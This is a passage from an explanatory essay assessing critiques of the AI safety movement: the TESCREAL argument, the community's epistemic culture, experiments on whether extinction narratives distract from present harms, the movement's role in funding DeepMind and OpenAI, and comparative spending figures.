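Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to both the origins of these ideas and how people use them. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that so many companies want to build AGI because of a group of overlapping ideologies whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give priority to the far future.

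Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those who want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers avoid accountability.

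The eugenic ancestry is partly documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. More recent evidence of racism includes a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, in which he made a racist claim about intelligence and used a slur. He apologised for the message and repudiated it in January 2023. Yudkowsky's habit of ranking intelligence above everything else also uncomfortably resembles the eugenicists' practice of ranking people by intelligence.

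But an idea isn't wrong just because it has objectionable origins. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression partly to advance eugenics, and people of all political views now use both. Globaïa, which publishes a simplified guide to the paper, also notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to the ideologies in the bundle, and that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described.

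The Principles are also mixed evidence on this point. Yudkowsky rejected versions of the singularity in which a person's fate depends on their "native intellectual talents". He insisted on a singularity for everyone partly because he feared that opponents would otherwise call its supporters Nazis and be right. A written principle doesn't show how members treated other people, but it does show that someone can expect a singularity without wanting it to benefit only an elite.

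Gebru and Torres also have a technical objection that doesn't depend on history. They want researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, notes that the applications of AGI are "undefined". Nobody can draw up a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do anything, whereas an engineer can test a bridge because she knows roughly what will cross it.

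MIRI's staff would agree with much of that. They also think nobody should build such a system now, mainly because they fear it would kill everyone. Gebru and Torres are more concerned about who would control it and whom it would harm. The two sides therefore disagree much less about what companies should build than about who is to blame for the race.

### A community with its own methods

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how a fairly small group became so influential. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they describe overlapping groups of effective altruists, longtermists and existential risk researchers as a single "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge.

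They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to work ethically. She joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about the future of AI. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads research on the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her main decisions also influences companies, universities, journalists and governments.

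Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These can reinforce each other. Students may change careers because of a forecast that AGI will arrive soon, their research makes the danger seem more credible, and prizes reward further work on it. Large donations also help hold the community together. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many such projects through his Future Fund, which collapsed with his exchange, FTX, later that year.

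This is a useful description of how the community works, but it can't establish whether the community's beliefs are false. People who reinforce each other's views can preserve an error, or a truth that outsiders have missed. Still, agreement among people who trained together should count for less than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. Hinton and Bengio are more persuasive because they had spent decades in academic machine learning before they began to warn about extinction.

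Distance from universities also has advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's "baggage" but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Safety researchers can publish quickly and choose subjects that journals might reject, but they may meet fewer people who disagree with their basic assumptions.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

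Many critics think this community has diverted attention from biased software, misinformation and surveillance. In a 2023 *Scientific American* article, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take a more moderate position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), writing that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes both short-term and long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions undermine effective governance.

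Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument step by step. According to its first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
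- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk does all this, it distracts people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the claim about investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed people about extinction. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. They point out that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as well as executives. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so readers have some reason to check their arguments carefully.

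The reasoning about investment is sound, but the critics' case doesn't require all four effects. If legislators have time for only one AI bill and choose one about superintelligence, they neglect present harms whether or not investment has risen.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the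 answers.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
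| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In February, that worry rose slightly. The best evidence for distraction is that it fell by 0.42 points in May, but this narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and Hoes and Gilardi did not find the drop again in June. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

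These large experiments, whose hypotheses were published in advance, are good evidence against the simple idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But participants answered after reading a few headlines once, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of such coverage.

The experiments also leave out an important way one subject can displace another. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may have no room that day for one about a biased hiring program. The control group in the experiments read nothing, so nobody in the existential group missed a story about present harms that they would otherwise have read. Legislators have limited time and foundations limited budgets, so either could neglect present harms even if voters cared about them as much as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*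 (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

Governments and foundations have a mixed record. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act regulates both software used in hiring, credit and policing and the most powerful general models. Ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million in November 2023 for work that mostly concerns present harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit that month, however, concentrated on the most advanced systems and gave present harms much less time. Policy still addresses present harms, but nobody knows how much more attention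 they would have received if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

### Did the movement speed up what it feared?

Until about 2002 Yudkowsky openly wanted to hasten superintelligence, so any acceleration before then was intentional. The Singularity Institute may have kept speeding up AI after he concluded that it could kill everyone, which would be more awkward.

The clearest case is DeepMind. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) describes how Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He spoke there in August 2010 and showed a slide with the company's name, which had not appeared in public before. According to Hodson, the lecture was an "alibi", and Hassabis really needed a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. DeepMind went on to raise £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources,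 and Hassabis declined to be interviewed.

Hassabis has confirmed part of the story. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) relays a *New York Times* report about a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked to him about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million, roughly the sum Hodson gives in pounds. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel.

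The link between the Summit and DeepMind's first large investment is therefore well documented, but it doesn't show that Friendly AI persuaded Thiel to invest. Hodson reports that Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was the singularity taking too long, not a robot uprising. He was funding both the institute and a company that might bring about what the institute's researchers feared. His impatience was much closer to Yudkowsky's views in 2000 than in 2010.

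Tallinn's role in funding DeepMind was smaller than some accounts suggest. In a correction posted under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who appears to be Tallinn wrote that he had not joined the first round. His fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. In 2021, however, Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million.

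Anthropic's founders also knew the older debate. Timelines records that Amodei was on the first phone call in 2011 when Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute's work. This shows he heard the arguments early, but not that they led him to start a company ten years later.

OpenAI's founders left direct evidence of their reasoning. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book and thanked Amodei and Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for reading drafts of his posts on the subject. Three months later he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Google by then owned DeepMind,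 whose founders had met their first investor through the singularity movement, and DeepMind had become a reason to start OpenAI.

Altman's reasoning closely resembles the case for haste that Yudkowsky made in 2000. People who believe both that superintelligence is inevitable and that it matters enormously who builds it first have a strong motive to join the race to build it, even if they fear it.

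In February 2023 Altman went further and wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know why OpenAI was started. But he was also needling an opponent who wanted to stop his work, and "than anyone else" is hard to take literally.

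The breakthroughs that made modern AI possible came largely from people with no connection to the movement. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards. Google had started its own deep learning project the year before. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Big technology companies would almost certainly have invested heavily in these methods even if Hassabis had never met Thiel.

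Anyone who blames the Summit for today's race must believe that without the Summit, DeepMind would not have found its funding, that without DeepMind, nobody would have started OpenAI, and that without OpenAI, the race would have begun much later. If each claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all three are true is about 12 per cent. Even if the chain is partly wrong, the race might have begun a little later without the Summit. A delay of only a year or two would matter a great deal if Amodei is right about how much safety researchers could do with the time.

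Safety research may have sped up commercial AI. Christiano and his colleagues developed training from human judgements partly to make AI safer, but it also made language models far more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns). ChatGPT, which started the public boom later that year, used the same technique. Other companies might have discovered it soon anyway, since it improves their products.

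However, the movement may have made some AI developers more cautious. Hodson reports, citing an anonymous source, that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any future AGI. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it. DeepMind's founders also spent years seeking more independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had failed. This fits Hibbard's 2003 warning that owners, not researchers, would be in control.

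### How much money was involved?

The movement's budget was tiny. Timelines records that between December 2005 and February 2006, Thiel matched other people's donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, the sum Yudkowsky had thought would be enough to start building a superintelligence. Five years later, Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. Between these two offers, two former employees stole $118,803 from the institute.

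Spending on AI safety has grown greatly since then, but estimates of the total are poor. EA Crux Project, an online reference work that its makers have since replaced, estimated it at about $650 million a year for the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers. That is about $590,000 per worker, which is too much to be salaries alone. The total may include computing, or it may be too high.

Investment in AI itself is much larger. Swoboda and colleagues cite a figure of $25.2 billion for generative AI in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres for AI.

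| Money | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel's matching offer to the institute | 2005–2006 | Up to $100,000 |
| Thiel's investment in DeepMind | After the 2010 Summit | About $2.25 million |
| Tallinn and Evans's matching offer to the institute | 2010–2011 | Up to $125,000 |
| AI safety worldwide, rough estimate | Recent year | About $650 million |
| Investment in generative AI | 2023 | $25.2 billion |
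| Planned capital spending by four companies | 2026 | About $725 billion |

Thiel's stake in DeepMind was more than 20 times his matching offer to the institute. If the movement sped up AI, it did so mainly by introducing and persuading people, because its research budget was too small to make much difference.

By the same comparison, safety research can have diverted only a small share of the money in the rest of the AI industry. At the planned rate for 2026, the four companies would spend $650 million in about eight hours. But $650 million a year is a huge sum for charities that work on discrimination or surveillance, more than three times the $200 million that the ten foundations pledged in 2023. EA Crux Project also estimated that 85 per cent of the external funding for AI safety came from five sources, so if a few donors changed their minds, they could move more money than most of these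 charities will ever raise.
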